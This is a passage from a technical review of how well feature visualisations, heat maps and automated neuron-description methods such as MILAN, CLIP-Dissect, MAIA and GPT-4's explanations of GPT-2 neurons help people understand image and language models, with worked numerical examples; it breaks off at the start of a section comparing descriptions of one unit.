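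In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with optimised images. When participants saw only one example that strongly activated the unit, instead of eighteen images, accuracy fell to 73% with photographs and about 64% with optimised images. Experts on neural networks did no better than lay people. Units that looked especially clear in publications were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones, which weakens the suspicion that researchers had published only their best cases.

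Participants disagreed about how intuitive the optimised images were, and some found them exhausting to interpret, but the images clearly improved their predictions. Asking people whether they like an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them.

The comparison somewhat favours photographs, because the two test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but a participant can choose correctly for the wrong reason. If all the photographs that excite a cat unit also show sofas, someone who thinks it is a sofa unit will still pick the right picture.

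### Guessing the effect of covering a patch

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, removed this shortcut by making both test images copies of the same photograph. They covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each copy with the average colour of the pixels beneath it. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the unit's response most, and in the other, where it left the response highest. Participants chose the copy that still excited the unit more. Someone who thinks a cat unit responds to sofas would now tend to choose the copy in which the sofa is visible and the cat is covered.

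The researchers tested 50 crowd workers in each of five conditions. Accuracy was 60% without examples, about 67% with optimised images, and between 66% and 67% with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of examples, even though optimised images should suit this task because they supposedly isolate the feature that causes the response.

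People reached 60% without examples because some guesses are better than others. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered gives 63%, and so does always choosing the copy in which the square hides the less varied area, such as blue sky. So the examples added at most about four percentage points to what a simple rule achieves. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain this.

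The task may also have limited the results. The blurred photographs almost reveal where the important feature is, but even they did not help more. A square of fixed size can't cover every feature precisely, and for some images the two squares changed the response by similar amounts. Accuracy tended to be higher when the difference between their effects was larger.

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether photographs help people more than optimised images do, probably because the tasks were different. The change of participants doesn't explain it, because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task with crowd workers and again found photographs more helpful. Photographs seem to help people recognise the kind of picture a unit responds to, but neither photographs nor optimised images show very reliably which part of the picture matters.

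### Newer networks and less extreme images

Both experiments used Inception, which dates from 2014. Larger networks might have clearer units, because they have more units to spread their features over. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine networks with 6.8 to 89 million weights, including vision transformers and two networks trained like CLIP on 400 million captioned images. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units, of which about 76,000 passed checks for careless answers.

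None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than the first version of Inception. With photographs as examples, participants were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not significant. Participants did worse with optimised images than with photographs for every network on which the researchers tried both. Optimised images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were noticeably more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still better.

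In the earlier tests, the two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two networks, the researchers then replaced the most activating photograph with one from the 99th percentile, which still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were optimised images. It dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. People who study top-activating images therefore seem to learn what a unit does at its extreme but little about the rest of its range, as Gale and colleagues had argued for the butterfly unit.

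One defence is that the unit might respond to different things at different strengths, so the examples would not apply to the weaker photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues reject this because a unit's responses have a single peak and taper off smoothly. That doesn't seem conclusive. Suppose a unit responds to cats with values between 6 and 10 and to cars with values between 4 and 8. Because these ranges overlap, all the responses together could still form a smooth curve with a single peak. The top examples would then all show cats, and participants would fail on cars because the examples left them out. This would still be a fault of the explanation, but showing examples from the middle of the range might fix it.

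### Replacing the participants

Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. A program that compares images can do the same task for almost nothing. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) used an existing measure of image similarity to do this. The results agreed with the participants' responses for the early layers of a ResNet-50 but were less accurate for later layers.

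Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, used a newer similarity measure, DreamSim, that its developers had adjusted to match human judgements. For each test photograph, the program computes the average similarity to the strongly exciting examples and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly exciting ones. Suppose this gives 0.6 - 0.3 = 0.3 for the right photograph and 0.4 - 0.4 = 0 for the wrong one. The right photograph leads by 0.3, and an S-shaped curve turns this lead into a probability of choosing correctly:

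*probability* = 1 / (1 + *e* to the power of -(*lead* / 0.16)) = 0.87

A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of photographs. The paper's formula multiplies the lead by 0.16 instead of dividing by it. This is probably a mistake, because no unit could then score above 0.65, and the paper reports scores of 0.99.

The score correlates at 0.80 with people's accuracy on single units. Only about 30 people judged each unit, so the accuracy figures are noisy, and the researchers estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only 0.82. For averages over whole networks, the correlation is 0.98. The researchers also used the score to pick the units they expected to be easiest and hardest in two networks, then tested 236 new participants on them. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores. This is stronger evidence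 than the correlations because the researchers made their predictions before testing the participants.

The researchers then scored over 70 million units in 835 networks. Inception's first version scored highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about -0.5. The features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored no better overall than the layer's original units in a first, exploratory comparison, which is disappointing for a method meant to produce features with a single meaning.

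A high score does not mean that a unit is important or well understood. A ResNet-50 with random weights scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour, which is easy to match. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that more complex detectors replace simple ones for colours and shapes. If so, training a network for a high score might produce units that are easy to recognise but not very useful.

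A single number also does not show why a unit is hard to understand. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate measures, including one for how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and another for whether they have several distinct themes. It compares some of these measures with human judgements in user studies.

### Learning to predict a classifier from heat maps

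Researchers can test saliency maps by asking people to guess the classifier's label instead of a unit's response. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed participants photographs with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, heat maps. The participants then predicted the classifier's labels for new photographs without maps. Hiding the maps during prediction matters because a map can give away the answer without teaching anyone how the classifier works.

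The experiment had 1,150 participants, with about 30 in each group, and three tasks with two possible labels each. The first repeated the classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the background. The second used leaves that are hard for a lay person to tell apart, and the third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. One control group saw maps of what generally catches the eye in a picture, made without the classifier. Averaged over three sessions, participants predicted the label correctly this often:

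| Map shown during learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| What catches the eye | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM's gain of 21 percentage points on huskies and wolves is the strongest positive result for heat maps in these experiments. It also addresses an objection to Ribeiro and colleagues' original study, which had no comparison group. The gain can't come from looking at the photographs for longer or from seeing just any map, since the eye-catching maps did not help.

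On ImageNet, however, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps did six points worse than those who had seen none. With groups of this size the drop may be partly chance, but no other method helped either. ImageNet probably differed because of the kind of rule people had to learn. A heat map can show a rule about location, such as "it looks at the snow". If a classifier confuses two objects because of their texture, the map still just highlights the object, and the user doesn't learn that texture caused the mistake.

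Colin and colleagues found some support for this. Measures of how complex a map is and how hard it is to see which feature it refers to predicted failures better than measures of faithfulness did, so a faithful map can still be useless to a person. They name SmoothGrad as the most useful method, although Grad-CAM has the higher average in the table.

### Accepting or rejecting a label

Users more often want to know whether a particular label is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to accept or reject labels from a ResNet-34. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence (the probability it gave that label). Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three training photographs of the predicted class whose representations in the network were most similar to that of the photograph being judged.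 One type of heat map came from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier.

A third of the images were photographs with correct labels, a third were photographs with wrong labels, and a third were adversarial images, also with wrong labels. The average accuracies were:

| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
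| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Learned masks | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the training photographs helped most, and the differences between the heat maps were not significant. The photographs can show directly that a label is wrong. When the network called a bee-eater a lorikeet, the nearest training photographs of lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Grad-CAM often just marked the main object, whether the label was right or wrong.

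For dog breeds, people shown the training photographs or the learned masks did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence. An adversarial picture of a dog usually gets the label of a similar breed, so the nearest training photographs look convincing to non-experts. All five groups also did worse than they would have by rejecting every label, which would have been right about two thirds of the time, though they could not know that so many labels were wrong.

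The results change when Nguyen and colleagues leave out the adversarial images and weight the others by how often they occur in the real collections:

- On ImageNet, accepting every label above a fixed confidence is right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence reached 84.8%, and those who also saw heat maps gained another two to four points.
- On dog breeds, the same automatic rule is right 81.1% of the time. People with the confidence alone or with heat maps did worse than the rule, while those with training photographs reached 82.9%.

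Showing people training photographs of dogs can help or harm, depending on the mixture of images. Heat maps help with everyday objects, which most people can recognise themselves, but not with dog breeds they don't know. This suggests that the improvement on ImageNet comes largely from people's own knowledge.

The map of the most conspicuous object did about as well as Grad-CAM here, but a similar map was useless in the husky experiment, again because the tasks differ. Someone judging a label may only need to find and recognise the object, and any map of the object helps with that, but they need a map that depends on the classifier to predict what a classifier that relies on snow will do.

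Common scores for heat maps did not predict these results. The match between a map's bright region and a box people had drawn around the object had a correlation of at most 0.22 with users' accuracy. In a small follow-up, machine learning researchers also did better with examples. Accuracy was 76.7% for the six who saw training photographs and 68.0% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heat maps.

### Trust in wrong predictions

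Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, looked more closely at what happens when the classifier is wrong. (Their study is unrelated to TCAV, whose first author is a different Kim.) They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each and hid the names of the classes, so that people had to rely on the explanation. In one task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the correct class or the one they thought the classifier had predicted. Guessing gives 50% in the first task and 25% in the second. The results for Grad-CAM were:

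| | Bird species | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Found the correct class when the classifier was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Found the correct class when the classifier was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Found the classifier's choice when it was wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

Suppose the bird classifier is right for 80 of 100 photographs. Going by the first two rows, people would believe about 58 of the 80 correct predictions and 13 of the 20 wrong ones. Of the predictions they believed, 81% would be correct, compared with 80% if they believed every prediction, so the heat map was almost useless for catching errors in bird species.

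The last two rows show especially clearly that the heat maps gave people some help in predicting the classifier's answer but almost no help in judging whether it was right. When the classifier got a bird wrong, people could identify its choice from the maps about twice as often as chance, but they found the correct species no more often than by guessing.

Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. Their results don't prove that the explanations caused this belief, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. The researchers left this group out because a photograph without class names or explanations would give people no basis for a judgment. Perhaps people simply assume that a computer is usually right.

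Participants liked having explanations even though these did little to help them find the classifier's errors. They rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 after learning how they had done. They would give up the explanations only for a classifier that was on average 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones such as driving.

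The same studies tested two classifiers that justify a label by pointing to similar patches in training photographs, called prototypes. When the classifier was right, people picked the correct species from four options 54.5% of the time with one design and 33.8% with the other. For the second design, people's ratings of how similar the patches looked barely correlated with the classifier's own scores (0.06). *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that such fine-grained ratings are unreliable and that HIVE hid the similarity values these classifiers use. The low figures may therefore partly reflect how HIVE presented the explanations.

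Crowd workers judging birds are also quite different from doctors judging scans. A radiologist can often recognise a wrong label without help, as lay people can with everyday objects, but a mistaken belief about a scan does far more harm. Kim and colleagues call for tests with experts in real applications, and it would be risky to assume that either the gains or the failures carry over to medical imaging.

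### Finding a fault nobody suspects

The snow in the wolf photographs was an easy shortcut to spot. Adebayo, who had led the work on sanity checks, studied harder ones in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). The paper accepts that explanations have often revealed shortcuts that people already knew or suspected, but concludes that the methods struggle to reveal unexpected ones.

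This fits the experiments with heat maps. If a bright patch covers both the cat and the cushion beneath it, a user who already suspects the cushion will look at more photographs and perhaps cover the cushion, while a user without that suspicion will see a patch in about the right place. Nguyen and colleagues also report an earlier finding by Adebayo and colleagues that people debugging a model with heat maps relied heavily on its predicted labels instead. Relying on labels makes it easy to notice wrong ones but hard to notice a shortcut that produces correct ones.

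The evidence so far on whether naming the concept helps is discouraging. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial images in which the researchers knew exactly which features biased the classifier. Neither concept-based explanations nor altered versions of the image helped people identify those features better than no explanation did.

The participants in these experiments never had to go on to repair a classifier. The closest example of a repair is probably Selvaraju and colleagues' classifier for doctors and nurses. Grad-CAM led the researchers to rebalance the training photographs, and the classifier's accuracy rose. But nobody tested whether a second team without Grad-CAM would have found the bias by counting the men and women in the pictures.

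## Describing units in words

Network Dissection can only label a unit with words from a fixed list. From 2022, researchers built programs that write a phrase for a unit, or choose from a list that anyone can extend. These programs use one trained network to describe the units of another, so a wrong description may come from a fault in the describing network rather than anything odd about the unit.

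### Learning from people's descriptions

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which learned to describe units from human-written examples. The researchers took 20,000 units from seven networks and found the 15 images that activated each unit most. A mask on each image showed where the unit's response was among its highest 1%. For each unit, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk described what the marked regions had in common, and the researchers trained a captioning network on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. To describe a new unit, MILAN takes 15 masked images and returns a phrase.

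A captioner tends to prefer safe phrases that fit almost anything, so MILAN corrects for how common a description is:

*score of d* = ln *p(d | regions)* - 0.2 x ln *p(d)*

The first probability is how likely a person is to describe these regions as *d*, and the second is how likely a person is to use *d* for any unit. Suppose "animals" has probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05, and "cat faces" has 0.08 and 0.001. The captioner alone would choose "animals". With the correction, "animals" scores -1.70 and "cat faces" scores -1.14, so MILAN chooses "cat faces". MILAN compares only the 50 or so phrases that the captioner finds most probable, so it cannot choose a correct phrase outside this group.

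MILAN's mistakes often come from the limits of its training examples. It described a unit that responded to brass instruments and other yellow and green things as "noodle dishes", and a unit that people called "sea life" as "similar color patterns". It described a unit that responded to crowds as "athletes", which describes the surroundings of the marked regions. It described only the dog faces for a polysemantic unit that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes.

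Even imperfect descriptions let researchers search a network for particular kinds of units. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in a corner of half the images. On test images with a random class name in the corner, the network was 58.8% accurate, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Removing 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points, but the researchers used misleading images to decide when to stop removing units. Without them, the gain was 3.1 points. When the researchers removed units in a similar order but ignored the descriptions, accuracy rose by less than one point, which is good evidence that the descriptions contained useful information.

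The same kind of search still found 142 units for human faces in networks trained on a version of ImageNet with all faces blurred, compared with 213 in networks trained on the ordinary version.

### Matching a unit to a list of words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without human descriptions by using CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The method takes the network under study, any collection of unlabelled images, and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP computes the similarity between every image and every word. The method also averages the unit's activation map for each image, then returns the word whose similarities across the images best match the unit's responses.

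Four photographs and two words are enough to show the idea, with invented numbers:

| Photograph | Unit's response | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "sofa" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cat on a lawn | 8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dog on a sofa | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Empty sofa | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The cosine between the unit's responses and the "cat" column is 0.98, compared with 0.48 for "sofa", so the label is "cat". On real collections the cosine worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that hardly excite the unit. Oikarinen and Weng therefore used a measure close to MILAN's, which scores a word by how well it fits the images that excite the unit most, corrected for how well it fits images in general.

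The method takes only about four minutes to label all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50, and the user can swap in a better version of CLIP at any time. But the labels can only be as good as the word list. The researchers tested this on the network's last layer, where each unit computes the score for one class and the right label is the name of that class. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the labels' average similarity to the class names was 0.42 with Broden's words, 0.53 with the 20,000 common words, and 0.97 with ImageNet's own class names. Nobody can supply a list known to contain the right labels for units in a middle layer.

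Averaging the activation map also discards where the unit responded. CLIP processes the whole photograph, so if every sofa in the collection has a cat on it, a sofa unit could easily get the label "cat". Oikarinen and Weng mention that the labels are sometimes too high-level for the unit, as "zebra" would be for a unit that detects stripes.

### Testing candidates on generated pictures

A single word is often too little for a unit in a middle layer. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, put together a longer pipeline called Describe-and-Dissect from existing models, without training a new one:

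1. Find the images that excite the unit most, including crops of the regions where it responds.
2. Have BLIP, a captioning model, write a caption for each image.
3. Have GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, summarise what the captions have in common in five candidate descriptions.
4. Have Stable Diffusion generate ten pictures for each candidate, and run all fifty through the network under study.
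5. Return the candidate with the best score.

The fourth step can separate features that always occur together in the photographs. If the candidates are "cats" and "sofas", the generated pictures probably include cats without sofas and sofas without cats, so the unit's responses show which feature activates it.

The scoring somewhat weakens this test. The method orders the candidates by how highly their five best pictures rank among all fifty, and gives the first candidate a factor of 4, the second 3, and so on down to 0. It then multiplies this factor by how much the candidate's pictures resemble the unit's top photographs. Suppose "cats" comes first with a resemblance of 0.6 and "cats on sofas" comes second with 0.85. Their scores are 4 x 0.6 = 2.4 and 3 x 0.85 = 2.55, so the longer description scores higher even though its pictures activated the unit less. The chosen description can therefore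 mention sofas just because the top photographs all happen to show them.

GPT-3.5 receives the captions but not the images. A captioning model will usually mention a cat but rarely the direction of its fur, so the candidates for a texture unit may all be wrong, and the last steps can then only yield the closest of them. The image generator must also be able to draw what the candidate describes.

### Descriptions with weights

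MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect start from the images that activate a unit most, and CLIP-Dissect gives these images most of the weight. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect on the network such images account for. They set each unit in a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how this changed the network's loss and accuracy on every image in ImageNet's validation set. On average, a unit's top 15 images accounted for only 0.258% of its total effect, though that is about nine times their share of the images. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

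Their alternative describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, for example

*predicted response* = 3 x *P(dog)* + 2 x *P(cat)*

where *P(dog)* is the probability that the image shows a dog. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, estimates these probabilities. A photograph with *P(dog)* = 0.9 and *P(cat)* = 0.1 gets a prediction of 2.9, and an empty sofa gets 0. The method takes in the unit's responses to all images, not just the strongest, and searches for the weights that predict them best. It adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another concept no longer helps enough.

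For unit 136 in the last block of the ResNet-50, the formula begins with 2.78 x snowmobile + 2.60 x ski + 1.97 x sled. The unit responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Labels based on the top images miss the weaker response. Unit 136 is a real example of the problem illustrated in the previous section by a hypothetical unit that responds to cats at one strength and to cars at another.

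A person still has to interpret the formula. The words for unit 136 came from ImageNet's class names and broader categories, which all name things, so the reader has to guess that snowmobiles, skis and sleds stand for snow. Like CLIP-Dissect, the method does not take into account where in the image the unit responds, which makes it less suitable for early layers. Its predictions were better than those from earlier descriptions, but their correlation with the ResNet-50 units' real responses was only 0.38 on average.

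### An agent that runs experiments

A researcher who suspects that a unit responds to bow ties would test it on pictures with and without them. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) automated such experiments with MAIA. It consists of GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and a set of tools that the model uses by writing short Python programs. The tools retrieve a unit's 15 top images from ImageNet, generate images from text, edit existing images, and return the unit's response to any image and the region that caused it.

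Suppose the top images all show cats on sofas. MAIA might generate an image of a cat on a lawn, which gives a response of 8, and one of an empty sofa, which gives 0. It might then replace the cat in one photograph with a dog, which lowers the response from 9 to 1. MAIA decides when to stop testing, then returns a short label and a longer description. In real runs, it compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, and added antelope horns to a horse. Such pictures are rare in any collection, so no method that relies on photographs could have run these tests.

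The researchers also built 85 artificial units with known behaviour, such as one that responds to a dog only if there is also a leash. People who compared descriptions with the units' true behaviour liked MAIA's about as much as those written by human experts.

MAIA fails when its tools fail. The editing tool sometimes leaves in an object it was told to remove, such as a bow tie, and the unit's unchanged response then looks like evidence that the bow tie doesn't matter. The researchers therefore tell MAIA to request replacements, such as a plain shirt instead of the bow tie. MAIA also tends to look for confirmation of its first guess and to draw conclusions from a few images. To counter the first tendency, it can ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, to describe the pictures. Rott Shaham and colleagues write that a person still has to supervise MAIA.

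In their most useful test, a ResNet-18 had learned to recognise four dog breeds from training images in which each breed appeared against its own kind of background. MAIA examined 50 of the most informative units in the last layer and picked 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. The researchers then trained a new classifier on these units alone, still with the biased images:

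| Units used | Accuracy when the backgrounds change |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 73.1% |
| 22 at random | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by a standard statistical method | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |
| 22 chosen by the statistical method using unbiased images | 86.5% |

The comparison with other sets of 22 units shows that the improvement did not come simply from using fewer units. Someone with unbiased images can still do better without an agent.

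### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

In May 2023, after MILAN and before MAIA, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied automatic description to a language model. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each neuron produces one number per token.

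For each neuron, GPT-4 reads the text excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly, along with the neuron's response to each token, and writes a short explanation. In a second step, called simulation, GPT-4 receives only this explanation and new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's response to every token. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses.

Take an excerpt of five tokens and two possible explanations:

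| Token | Real response | Predicted from "words about cats" | Predicted from "living things and what they do" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| purred | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| me | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The real responses average 3, and so do the predictions from the first explanation. For each token, the two deviations from the average are multiplied, and the products add up to 9 + 35 + 4 + 9 + 3 = 60. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the real responses and 80 for the predictions. The correlation is 60 divided by the square root of 48 x 80, or 0.97. The second explanation scores only 0.72, because its predictions include a strong response to "me". Doubling all the predictions would not change either score, so GPT-4 has to predict the pattern of responses but not their scale.

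OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were not very interesting. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, but GPT-4's scores rose when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing how the neurons responded to them.

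An explanation can also score highly and still be inaccurate. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose "stop" appears 100 times in a text, 12 times after "don't" and 8 times after "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers all 20 responses but is wrong for the other 80 appearances, a precision of 20%. The explanation "stop after don't" predicts no false responses but misses 8 of the 20 real ones. EleutherAI argues that simulation favours explanations that are too broad, because a test text may contain few of the cases that would expose them. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found that even the explanations GPT-4 had scored highest were far from faithful.

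### From images to text and back

The project had direct links to the work on image classifiers. Nick Cammarata, who first had the idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, had studied curve detectors and polysemantic units in Inception, and Gabriel Goh, another member of the group, had led the study of CLIP's multimodal units. Bills and colleagues also look at one neuron at a time and characterise it by the examples that activate it most, as Zhou and colleagues did for scene classifiers in 2014.

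The weaknesses carried over as well. The main limitations OpenAI lists include neurons with many distinct meanings and neurons for concepts that people have no word for. The method also doesn't explain how a neuron affects the rest of the model. A neuron that responds to full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, but the explanation would be "full stops" in both cases. Le and colleagues' study of the cat unit also left this out.

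Describing single neurons was probably a poor choice in GPT-2, too. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a seminar page on the paper, Bills and colleagues also searched for directions, or weighted sums of neurons, that were easy to explain. They started with a random direction, then repeatedly explained it and adjusted it to raise its score. The resulting directions in one layer scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions, because only they were adjusted to raise the score. Still, the result fits the finding from vision that concepts are often spread over several units.

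MILAN already described units in its own phrases, but a general language model could do this without training on descriptions of neurons. The more important novelty was scoring descriptions by simulation, which uses a description to predict the unit's responses and compares the predictions with the actual responses. A computer can do this for every unit in a model. MILAN's phrases had been compared with what people wrote, which shows whether a description is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

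In their 2024 paper, Oikarinen and Weng applied simulation to image models. Their simulator, a version of SigLIP, estimates how likely each concept in the description is to be present in an image. They argue that different models should write the description and predict from it, because two copies of one model may share a misunderstanding. Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 for both steps. If GPT-4 wrongly treated "mouser" as a word for a dog, it could describe a dog neuron as "mousers", predict the neuron's responses well, and mislead human readers.

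Oikarinen and Weng also adapted a second score from Bills and colleagues, which measures whether the description captures what matters to the network's output. They replace the unit's responses with the predicted ones and measure how much the network's loss changes:

*ablation score* = 1 - (*change with predicted responses*) / (*change with the unit fixed at its average*)

If fixing the unit at its average changes the loss by a total of 0.10 and inserting the predictions changes it by 0.09, the score is 0.1. The descriptions with weights averaged 0.07 on the ResNet-50, so they replaced the unit only slightly better than a constant did.

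### A searchable catalogue of units

SemanticLens, from 2025, places each unit in CLIP's space of images and texts before attaching any words to it. Its developers work at Fraunhofer HHI, a German research institute, which reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes cropping a unit's top images to the relevant region, converting each crop into a vector with CLIP or a similar model, and averaging the vectors. About 30 images per unit are enough for a stable average on ImageNet.

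A user can then type a word, and the program finds the units whose vectors are closest to it. In a ResNet-50, a search for "person" found units for hijabs and for dark skin, and the network used the dark-skin units to recognise steel drums. A search for "watermark" found units for text printed over photographs. The program can also label every unit from a list the user supplies, leaving a unit unlabelled if no word fits better than an empty text. These unlabelled units are often worth inspecting. Those that mattered for the class "ox" included units for palm trees, for watermarks and for Indian people, who often appeared in the training photographs of oxen.

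The researchers checked this by generating pictures without an ox. When a picture showed only a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person, the network rarely confused it with an ox. When it showed all three, "ox" was among the five most probable labels more than half the time. This is better evidence than the labels alone, because it shows an effect on the network's output.

Averaging image vectors works badly for polysemantic units. Suppose half of a unit's top images are cats with the vector (1, 0) and half are cars with the vector (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), whose cosine with either word is 0.71. If the list also contains a phrase at (0.7, 0.7), perhaps "pet carrier", its cosine is 1 and it becomes the label, even though the unit doesn't respond to pet carriers. The researchers also split each unit's images into two groups and compute 1 minus the cosine between the groups. The result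 is 1 for cats and cars and near 0 for two groups of cats. Users can then at least see which labels to distrust.

### Other networks, features and explainers

Most of these methods also work on vision transformers, with some loss of detail. Hernandez and colleagues trained a version of MILAN only on descriptions of convolutional units. Its descriptions of transformer units matched people's descriptions roughly as well as its descriptions of units in a convolutional network it had not been trained on. CLIP-Dissect and the weighted descriptions need only one number per image, so they depend little on the type of network. SemanticLens crops images using a procedure that did not yet exist for transformers, so its developers enlarged the unit's map of responses instead.

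Units are harder to describe in models that take in both images and text. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the approach of Bills and colleagues to these models, which requires predicting a unit's response to each image patch as well as each word. GPT-4o, the obvious choice of simulator, could identify what was in an image but could not locate objects precisely enough to predict responses patch by patch. SigLIP avoids this problem in Oikarinen and Weng's tests only because it predicts a single value for the whole image.

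Researchers are also moving from describing units to describing the features of sparse autoencoders. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses language models to write the explanations, because there are too many features for people to read through. Simulating every token takes a lot of compute at this scale, so EleutherAI tried a lighter test called detection. A model only predicts whether a whole passage contains the feature, which means a smaller model can do the scoring. In *AnyBottle* (2026), an agent modelled on MAIA labels visual features from a sparse autoencoder. The agent can retrieve, generate and edit images, and must settle on a description after 25 rounds.

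The models that write the explanations have changed too. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, which builds on MAIA's tools but can use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4V. SAIA can also reuse the results of earlier experiments. *AnyBottle* shortens MAIA's instructions to fit smaller models that run on the user's own computer.

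It is less clear how much a better explainer helps. OpenAI expected explanations to improve as the models writing them improved, and GPT-4, which did worse than people at this task in 2023, is now an old model. But Bau Lab notes that in Bills and colleagues' experiments, scores rose only slowly as the explainer got larger. If a neuron responds to five unrelated things, even a perfect explainer has to write a long description or an incomplete one.

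## Pictures and words compared on the same unit

A picture and a written description of a unit are often both based on the photographs that activate it most. The easiest way to see how little these photographs can establish is to imagine a unit whose behaviour is known exactly.

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 images, 2,000 show animals, 100 of those show cats, and 20 of the cats are black. A unit outputs 1 for each black cat and 0 for every other image. Its top 15 images all show black cats, so the descriptions "black cat", "cat" and "animal" all get a perfect score when checked against only those images.

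### Four descriptions of one unit

The descriptions differ greatly once the other images count too. The last row assumes that five of the black cats are kittens:

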